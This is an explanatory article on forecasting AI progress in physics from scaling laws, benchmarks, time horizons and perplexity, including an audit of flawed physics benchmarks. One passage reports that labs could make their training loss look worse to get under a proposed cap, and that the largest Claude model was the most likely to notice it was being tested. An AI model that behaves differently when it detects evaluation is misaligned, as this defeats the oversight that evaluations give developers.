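# Forecasting AI Progress in Physics and Other Sciences from Scaling Trends

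## The argument from preschooler to Olympiad medallist

Forecasting AI progress from scaling trends means projecting the growth of the inputs used to build AI systems, above all computing power, and estimating what the resulting systems could do. Researchers first used the method to estimate how well a larger program would predict text. They now use it for much broader questions, including when AI might do original work in physics and whether the laboratory sciences would follow. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known products built on them.

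Adam Brown, a theoretical physicist who taught general relativity at Stanford, leads Blueshift, a Google DeepMind team working on AI's scientific and reasoning abilities. He has made the case for physics in several versions of a lecture, including a public one, *Training Sand to Think*, given in Aspen, Colorado, on January 14, 2026 (recording at Aspen Public Radio, 2026). Brown wrote in its abstract that in half a decade LLMs had leapt from "babbling preschoolers to International Math Olympiad gold medallists, and now beyond". The Olympiad is the yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 by solving five of the six problems, as the blog essay *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* recounts.

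Brown has had to revise that sentence. The abstract for his Stanford colloquium on April 29, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics*, said LLMs had gone from preschooler "to undergraduate and beyond". He gave a colloquium under the same title on June 3, 2026 at the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Canada, and that abstract said "to graduate student and beyond" (Brown, 2026). The two abstracts are otherwise identical. School grades are a loose scale, and Brown seems to keep the Olympiad medallists for general audiences rather than use them as a stage between undergraduate and graduate student, since they still appear in the description of the public lecture at Perimeter, which Video Highlight's *Training Sand to Think* reproduces.

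Brown has firmer evidence than the abstracts. In Dwarkesh Patel's December 2024 podcast interview *Adam Brown*, Brown described giving successive models the unpublished final exam from his graduate course in general relativity. Three years earlier, the models had scored zero. A year earlier, they did about as well as a weak student. By the time of the interview, they got nearly everything right, and he was retiring the exam.

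The argument for expecting more of this has four steps. Companies spend more money on computation for training. More computation, together with better training methods, lowers a model's error in predicting text. Models with lower error turn out to be better at tasks people care about. Better models then produce scientific results. An economist could check the first step and a physicist the last, but very few people could check all four.

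### How engineers make a language model

The first stage is pre-training. Engineers start with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, have random values. They feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

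Researchers measure a network's success by its prediction error, called the loss. This is the average of $-\ln p$ over all the tokens in a large body of text, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct token. A network that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a tenth would have a loss of 2.3. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. Those two networks would have perplexities of 2 and 10, as if they were choosing at random among two or ten options.

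The usual explanation for how learning to predict text could produce a physicist is that predicting some texts well takes more than grammar. For example, being able to do mechanics helps a great deal in predicting the next line of a worked mechanics solution. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that this process is central to AI, and that the field's many other techniques are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

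The most important of those techniques, for physics at least, is reinforcement learning. Engineers give the pre-trained model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model writes many attempts, a checker marks them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more probable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest assistants.

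Reinforcement learning also made it worthwhile to let models reason at length. A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, trying approaches and dropping some of them, so it uses more computation on hard questions than on easy ones. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Physics problems suit this approach fairly well. Brown explained to Patel that solving one usually means first turning a question in words into a mathematical one, which takes knowledge of physics, and then solving the mathematics.

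### Compute and the scaling law

"Compute" is the field's word for the amount of calculation, and its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the standard approximation for training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network predicts a token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the algorithm works out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

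The link from compute to prediction error has the best evidence of the four. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many networks of different sizes and found that the loss fell in a regular way as they increased the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute. (This is the same Kaplan, six years earlier.) Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details of the network's shape, such as how many layers it had, mattered little within a wide range. The pattern is a power law, and a common way to write it is

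$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, since nobody can predict every next word, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. Taking logarithms shows why people describe a scaling law as a straight line:

$$\log(L - L_\infty) = \log a - \alpha \log C$$

The excess error falls along a line of slope $-\alpha$ on axes where each step is a factor of ten. The slope is gentle. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the excess error, and ten million times the compute still leaves 45% of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point in general terms and warns that slopes differ between experimental regimes, so a scaling law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

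Time enters the formula only through the growth of compute. If compute multiplies by a factor $g$ every year, then each year $\log C$ rises by $\log g$ and the logarithm of the excess error falls by $\alpha \log g$. That steady fall depends on compute growing exponentially. If companies added the same quantity of compute each year, the yearly points would still lie on the line, but they would get closer and closer together.

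### Three claims in one argument

The argument contains at least three claims: that the inputs will keep growing, that ability will keep rising with them, and that science will advance as a result. Enthusiasts and sceptics both tend to accept or reject the whole argument, but a reasonable person could believe some of these claims and doubt others.

Further growth in the inputs depends on budgets, chip factories, electricity and the supply of text. In December 2024 Brown told Patel that CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, cost a lot more than a big training run, which was a fair hint at the time of how much room was left for growth. But people could also decide to stop that growth. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's record of falling prediction error and proposed using it for shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the idea, each lab would adopt limits based on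 loss and other measurements, and would stay below each limit until it reached some milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. Extrapolating past spending can't show whether labs will agree to that.

The scaling law is weaker evidence that ability will keep rising than it is taken to be, because it covers prediction error, or loss, rather than exam marks. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A good deal of recent progress seems to come from that later stage. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index of ability. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch dates a 90% acceleration in the best score to April 2024 and observes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning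 models and the labs' growing focus on reinforcement learning. In another analysis, Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length. The timing suggests that reasoning models and reinforcement learning contributed to the acceleration, but does not prove it.

Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, came closer to separating the two effects. Ivanov estimated how fast open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, improve on Epoch's index when the prediction error of the underlying pre-trained model stays the same. They improve 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a forecaster who watches only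 the scaling law will miss a large part of the progress, and one who extends the faster recent rate is relying mainly on reinforcement learning, which has been a steady trend for only about two years.

Concluding that science will advance requires yet another inference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar point about AI development. Public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) show a lot about what models can do, but measuring how much the models speed up AI development requires evidence from inside the companies. The same goes for physics, where the models' ability is no longer much in doubt. Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) describes a set of research problems that physicists had solved but never published, each about a day's work for people at the top of the field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them.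 But because people had chosen the questions and already found the answers, this result doesn't show how much the model would advance physics.

Brown is careful about this step. He told Patel that a person with a new sorting algorithm can run it to see whether it is faster, whereas respected physicists disagree for years about which directions are worth exploring, and "we definitely don't have a good verifier in physics". When he returned to the podcast in July 2026, Patel asked how far AI could get without experiments, and Brown's answer varied by field. General relativity is an encouraging case because Einstein needed little more than the special status of the speed of light and the fact that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Many models working in parallel could explore where each such clue leads. String theorists hope that something similar will work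 for quantum gravity, with mathematical consistency in place of experiment, but it will work only if very few consistent theories exist. In condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, an experiment is often the only way to find out which theory is right. A forecast that "science will advance" is therefore too coarse, and should specify a field and give some idea of how researchers in that field can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

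### What "if these trends continue" conditions on

Brown ends all of the abstracts by saying that the talk speculates about the future of physics "if these trends continue". Judging by the preceding sentences, these trends are the rise in ability and the progress in teaching models to reason. The condition therefore assumes that ability will keep rising, along with whatever growth in inputs that requires, and leaves open only the effect on physics. That's a good way to set up a lecture, but the abstracts don't argue that progress will continue.

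A forecast of this kind is conditional. It gives the probability of some outcome $A$ (say, an AI system producing a major new theory by a certain year) on the assumption $T$ that the trends hold. A prediction is the probability of $A$ with no assumption attached, and getting from one to the other takes two more numbers:

$$P(A) = P(A \mid T)\,P(T) + P(A \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)$$

Suppose someone thinks $A$ is 80% likely if the trends hold and 10% likely if they don't, and gives the trends a 50% chance of holding. Their overall probability for $A$ is therefore 45%, and quoting only the 80% would badly misstate their view.

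People do work out conditional forecasts that they don't expect to come true. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asks what would follow if the length of task that AI can complete doubled every month after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the first half of 2026. Starting from 87 hours of human work, seven doublings give 11,136 hours, or about 5.3 years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The author considers the hypothetical unlikely but examines it because it would matter so much if it were true. Slower doubling wouldn't refute the calculation, which is conditional on monthly doubling.

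This form of argument is weak when a forecaster never says which trend must continue, at what rate and until when, because the forecaster can always reply that the trends did not continue. The choice of rate also matters a lot, since more than one rate could be called "the trend". On Epoch's index, three more years at the recent pace would add 42 points, while three years at the pace of models without long reasoning would add 18.

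Brown did once give a rough date with no condition attached. He told Patel in December 2024 that inventing general relativity from the physics of 1900 may be the very last thing LLMs learn to do, and that they might manage it "perhaps in 10 years". That guess can be checked around the end of 2034, although a fair test would require training a model only on text written before Einstein began his work.

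## Choosing a measure of capability

Extending a trend in AI progress requires plotting ability against the date or the amount of compute. The date and compute are easy to measure, but ability has no natural unit, and the choice of unit can make the same history look like steady progress, a slowdown or a leap. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, says that claims about the pace of progress need an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that AI has no such scale, and that the existing measures all track something related to ability but not identical to it. That seems right, though a forecaster can still use an imperfect scale if they know how it distorts the trend.

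### School grades

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known comparison between AI models and school levels in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. Brown's comparison also starts at the preschool level, with "babbling preschoolers". GPT-2 could write a half-coherent story but made mistakes when counting to five, whereas GPT-4 could write sophisticated programs and reason through difficult school mathematics. Aschenbrenner added up the orders of magnitude of growth behind this progress to argue that a similar improvement was plausible by 2027.

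The school-grade ladder misleads because a model's abilities don't develop together the way a pupil's do. If a girl is in her last year of high school, we can infer that she remembers last week's lessons and can learn a new card game by watching. The same inference fails for GPT-4, which kept nothing from one conversation to the next and could miscount the letters in a word. The ladder also understates some of what models can do. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with questions up to the level of professional law and medicine, where guessing earns 25%. No elementary-school pupil would come close to that score.

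Aschenbrenner conceded that the comparison was difficult and flawed, but thought it was still informative. A lay reader can see from it which model is better and that the difference is large. But nobody can say whether the step from elementary school to high school is as big as the step from high school to a doctorate, so the scale can't be used to extrapolate a trend. It also has no level above the doctorate, which may be why Brown's abstracts end in "and beyond". For physics, the top level is ambiguous, because a graduate student both passes hard exams and begins to do original research, and a model could quite possibly do the first long before the second.

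### Why percentage scores bend

A benchmark score is at least a number. On MMLU, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. After that the gains shrank: GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. This looks like a stall, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, as Understanding AI points out, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%. (Physics benchmarks have errors of their own.)

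Scores would level off near the ceiling even if every question were sound. Better models gain points only on questions that earlier models got wrong, and near the ceiling few of those remain. The usual description is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. If ability rose by one unit every year, yearly scores might be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Someone who extrapolated from only the middle years would soon predict a score above 100%. Using only the last two or three scores, they would conclude that progress was ending, although ability was still rising at the same rate.

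Forecasters can partly undo the bend. For a benchmark called WeirdML V2, Epoch AI first rescales the raw score $p$ as

$$p' = \frac{p - g}{m - g}$$

where $g$ is the score from guessing and $m$ is the highest score anyone could get. Taking the log odds, $\ln\left(p'/(1-p')\right)$, then straightens the logistic curve. On MMLU, with $g$ at 25% and $m$ at 93.5%, the 11.5 points between GPT-2 and GPT-3 become 1.15 units. The 3.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 become 0.83 units, so the late gain was much less feeble than it looked. But this depends heavily on the ceiling. If $m$ were 100%, the late gain would be only 0.39. Near the top of a test, the estimate of progress depends as much on the quality of the answer key as on the models.

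### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Saturation is less of a problem if another, harder test takes over before the first one is used up. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks in this way. It rests on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who had sat different exams. In the standard two-parameter version, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

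$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the steepness of the curve. A computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the known scores.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 should score 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. A model that has taken only the hard one, and scored 73%, must have an ability of about 160, and it would score about 95% on the easy one. Predicting the hard score from such a high easy score is much less reliable, because a score between 93% and 97% on the easy benchmark would fit any ability from 156 to 165. Steep curves make this problem worse. Epoch AI expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly, while those with shallow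 curves can separate models over a wider range.

The ECI's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore had to fix two points on the scale, originally setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. IQ scales are arbitrary in the same way. Using a different scale for the same framework, Epoch estimates that the leading models gain about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The logistic formula makes steps on the ECI equal, but that doesn't show that they represent equal amounts of intelligence.

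The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, as wide as half a year of progress at the recent pace. The index's November 2026 revision introduced a Bayesian fit, which starts from a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope, and uses the test scores to narrow those ranges. A model tested on only three benchmarks keeps a wide range, which a forecaster can use in the projection instead of a single point.

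A Bayesian fit still reduces everything to one ability, so a model that improved only at physics could have the same increase in score as one that improved only at programming. A high score also doesn't imply competence at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. The two models in the title top the ECI, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

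### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a familiar unit, hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

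METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI agent makes six independent attempts at each task. METR then fits another logistic curve, this time against the logarithm of task length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

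Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, the curve gives 77% success on half-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. The same model's 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, so a quoted horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

The curve also doesn't show that success varies a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its horizon. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

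Even so, measured time horizons have grown rapidly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly saturated the test, and in May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Later models have mostly exceeded the range that the test can measure reliably. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks.

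The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR found 196 days for the period from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, so horizons grew about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. By October 2026 the fit from 2023 was 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The date when progress sped up also differs somewhat between scales. Epoch AI finds a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024, six months after the larger one on the ECI.

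METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, which are uncertain because some tasks have few or no successful human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

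*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time they take humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 began near the bottom of that flat stretch, so some of the growth in time horizons since then probably required little improvement in ability.

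These figures all cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other fields in 2025, horizons on mathematics contests, science questions and programming problems clustered at or above an hour, while horizons on operating a computer through its screen were about two minutes. METR found similar exponential trends across fields, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

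Exam-style science questions fit the method least well. Nearly everyone may fail a question because it requires one obscure fact that a specialist recalls in seconds, so the time a human takes is a poor guide to its difficulty. Questions that each take under an hour also cannot establish a horizon of a week.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated horizons with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. For September 2026, Naam's extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's own estimate is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the extrapolation is 133 and 177 times higher. The gap is probably inflated, because the 26.7 hours was converted from ECI scores rather than measured by METR, and some of the failures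 may have been on tasks nobody could do. But neither point easily explains a factor of more than a hundred.

METR's newer tasks suggest which kinds of work are hard for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations they produced useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction in physics looks more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

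### Perplexity

Perplexity can be measured without tasks. Pachocki proposed it as a shared metric partly because it doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and because it might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Keeping the code out of training guards against contamination, the presence of test material in the training data.

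GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 in November 2026. Equivalently, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. This modest-sounding gain separates the first ChatGPT from models that resolve open problems in mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

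The loss curve also has an odd shape. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz observes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Yet METR's horizon for OpenAI's models rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to 214 minutes with GPT-5. Some of the odd shape could be an artefact, because OpenAI changed its tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) during this period and its set of held-out code is small.

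Kaplan's reply for Anthropic in December 2026 included scores for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists them beside OpenAI's losses:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

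The first three models differ by 22 points but have almost the same loss, because the improvement came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was the weaker model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually gives a lower bound on its capability, but not an upper bound. This is the most damaging objection for a forecaster, because it applies whether or not anyone adopts perplexity as a limit.

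Kaplan's other objections concern what would happen if labs did adopt it. A lab could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last phase of pre-training, because customers don't pay for loss. A cap might also push labs towards small pre-trained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Among four recent Claude models that went through similar later training, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

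The labs' scales don't match either. Anthropic's figures run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, with 0.225 for an unreleased model. These figures don't show that Claude 1 is better than GPT-6.2 Astra, because each company tests on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word. If the total loss on a page is 1,000, a lab that cuts the page into 1,000 tokens reports a loss of 1.0 per token, while one that cuts it into 2,000 reports 0.5 for an equally good prediction. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix that problem, but the labs would still be testing on different code.

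Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. At the recent pace, the company would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the older pace, it would take about 17 and 28 months. Perplexity can therefore be used to forecast when the new abilities would arrive, if the right pace is known, but Pachocki admits not knowing what they would be.

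### What each scale can show about physics

| Scale | What it can show about physics | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| School grades | Roughly which courses a model could pass | Whether it could do the research expected of the same student |
| Percentage on a physics test | Ability on that kind of question, well below the ceiling | Any progress after saturation |
| ECI | The likely score on a physics benchmark that has a fitted curve | Progress in physics that differs from progress elsewhere |
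| Time horizon | How long a piece of physics a model can complete, if someone times physicists on it | Work without a clear task or a reliable check |
| Perplexity | Progress in the pre-training behind a physics model | Gains from reinforcement learning |

The ECI is probably the best of these measures for predicting exam-style results, because it has a long record and its curves convert a general score into an expected score on a particular test. Perplexity is more useful as an early sign of a change in pace. OpenAI and Anthropic measure it on code, and even on new physics papers, much of the loss would come from word choice.

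The time horizon comes closest to what a forecast about research needs, because it measures tasks by how long they take people, and this unit also applies to physics. The day-long research problems that GPT-6 Astra mostly solved give a rough first point on a physics curve. Longer horizons are harder to interpret. Einstein spent about eight years on general relativity, much of it working out what the problem was. A model that could reliably finish eight-year tasks with clear instructions might still be unable to identify such a problem.

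## Finding out what models can do in physics today

A trend line needs a current value as well as a scale, and for most of 2026 the best-known values for physics were far too low. CritPt is the clearest case. According to Epoch AI, more than 50 physicists wrote its 71 unpublished problems and modelled them on a beginner's first research project. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the first results, in late 2025, with 9.1%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 led the public leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, with 35.7%. But by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had already scored 87.5% on a corrected version of the test. A straight line through the two earlier scores rises by 27 points a year and doesn't reach 87.5% until late 2028. That forecast would be two years late because the scores behind it were too low, and a more sophisticated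 curve through the same scores would have the same problem.

### An audit of six benchmarks

The corrected score comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group based mainly at Yale. The group wanted to know why physicists who use these models rate them highly even though the models score poorly on benchmarks. They used six benchmarks in which every question should have one definite answer. UGPhysics (undergraduate level), PHYBench (up to Physics Olympiad level) and PRISM-Physics (more advanced) consist largely of exercises and exam questions from public sources. Specialists wrote the other three from scratch. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of difficult academic questions. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, and CritPt covers most areas of research physics.

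Professors and graduate researchers reviewed questions from their own subfields and classified the errors by source. They recorded a model error if the question was sound and the model's answer was wrong, and a grader error if the marking software had rejected a right answer. They recorded a benchmark error if the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or if the official answer was wrong.

Some of the mistakes in these benchmarks are embarrassing. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight $P$. GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, which equals the official answer of $\sqrt{6}P/18$, but the grader gave no credit. A multiple-choice question in PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector, without giving a distance or a speed. A CritPt problem asks for the energy of a model of a magnet but doesn't specify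 which of two standard spin conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

On four of the benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 250 of 502 questions. The reviewers blamed the benchmark for 143 of these failures, the grader for 95 and the model for 12, or about 5%. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt they reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, and found flaws in 51 out of 106. They repaired flawed questions on those two benchmarks where they could, dropped them from the other four, and marked everything again with a single LLM-based grader. GPT-5.6-Sol's scores changed as follows:

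| Benchmark | Questions before | Score before | Questions after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 83.0% | 82 | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 26.5% | 87 | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 13.0% | 74 | 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 47.3% | 116 | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 49 | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 54 | 87.5% |

These are averages over four attempts at each question, or five for the first CritPt score. Other models also improved, including Claude Fable 5, which went from 28.6% to 78.2% on CritPt. The models still made real mistakes. In all four attempts at one HLE-Physics question, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers.

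### How far to trust the corrected scores

The audit has a selection problem on the four benchmarks where reviewers saw only the model's failures. They could drop flawed questions that the model had failed but not those it had passed, which still counted as correct. On HLE-Physics, the original score of 47.3% on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers. If all of these were among the 116 questions that reviewers kept, dropping the other 86 would have raised the score to 82% without any regrading. The corrected score is 78.7%, so dropping questions could account for the entire rise.

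The same is true of UGPhysics. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, though, dropping questions could have raised the scores only to about 30% and 18%, respectively, and the rest of the increase came from better grading.

Dropping broken questions is still right, and Ansari and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6-Sol often solved a question correctly when the official answer was wrong, so the dropped questions aren't simply the ones it found hard. But a fair audit would also have checked the questions it passed for flaws. Auditing the questions GPT-5.6-Sol failed may also have favoured it over its rivals. It and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.3% and 47.0% on HLE-Physics before the audit, and were three points apart afterwards.

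The reviewers' judgement is another source of error. On these four benchmarks, the reviewers were doctoral students who could see an AI-written preliminary review. Two of them looked at 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on 56. In 34 of those cases, they disagreed only about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader, which doesn't change the verdict on the model. In the other 22, or 11% of the 196, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't. A third reviewer settled every disagreement.

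CritPt needs separate treatment because its reviewers checked 56 of the 70 problems regardless of how the model had done. The official answers are secret and the grading server returns only an overall score, so the reviewers solved the problems themselves, one specialist per problem, and used their solutions as the answer key. They could use AI tools as long as they verified the results. If an AI tool made the same mistake as the model under test, that mistake could in principle have ended up in the key.

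GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on CritPt with the original wording of all 56 problems, and 87.5% after 19 were repaired and two dropped. About 50 of the 55 points it gained therefore came from the way the problems were run and marked, and only about five from fixing the questions. Ansari and colleagues think faulty grading is the main reason, as it was on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. That's likely, but they couldn't see the server's individual marks, and the test conditions also differed. Artificial Analysis gave the models no agent harness (the software that lets a model run code and use other tools), whereas the auditors gave GPT-5.6-Sol one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the audit and still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%, so tools can't explain the whole rise.

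The published score is far too low even under pessimistic assumptions. If GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all 14 unreviewed problems, it would still have scored 66% on the full set with the original wording, twice the official 32.3%. Anthropic also had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on that version. The two corrected scores aren't directly comparable because the models, questions and graders differ, but it would be odd for two separate groups to get such similar results if the original marks were right. The original score is useless as a measure of what the model can do, though the corrected one could easily be off by several points.

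CritPt now has a revised version, CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a hard subset of 40 of v2's 70 problems in the company's overall index, along with a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam. Scores on the original CritPt remain online, so a forecaster could still use them by mistake. In mathematics, the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) likewise records corrections to 123 problems and the removal of five more.

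### Fifty new problems

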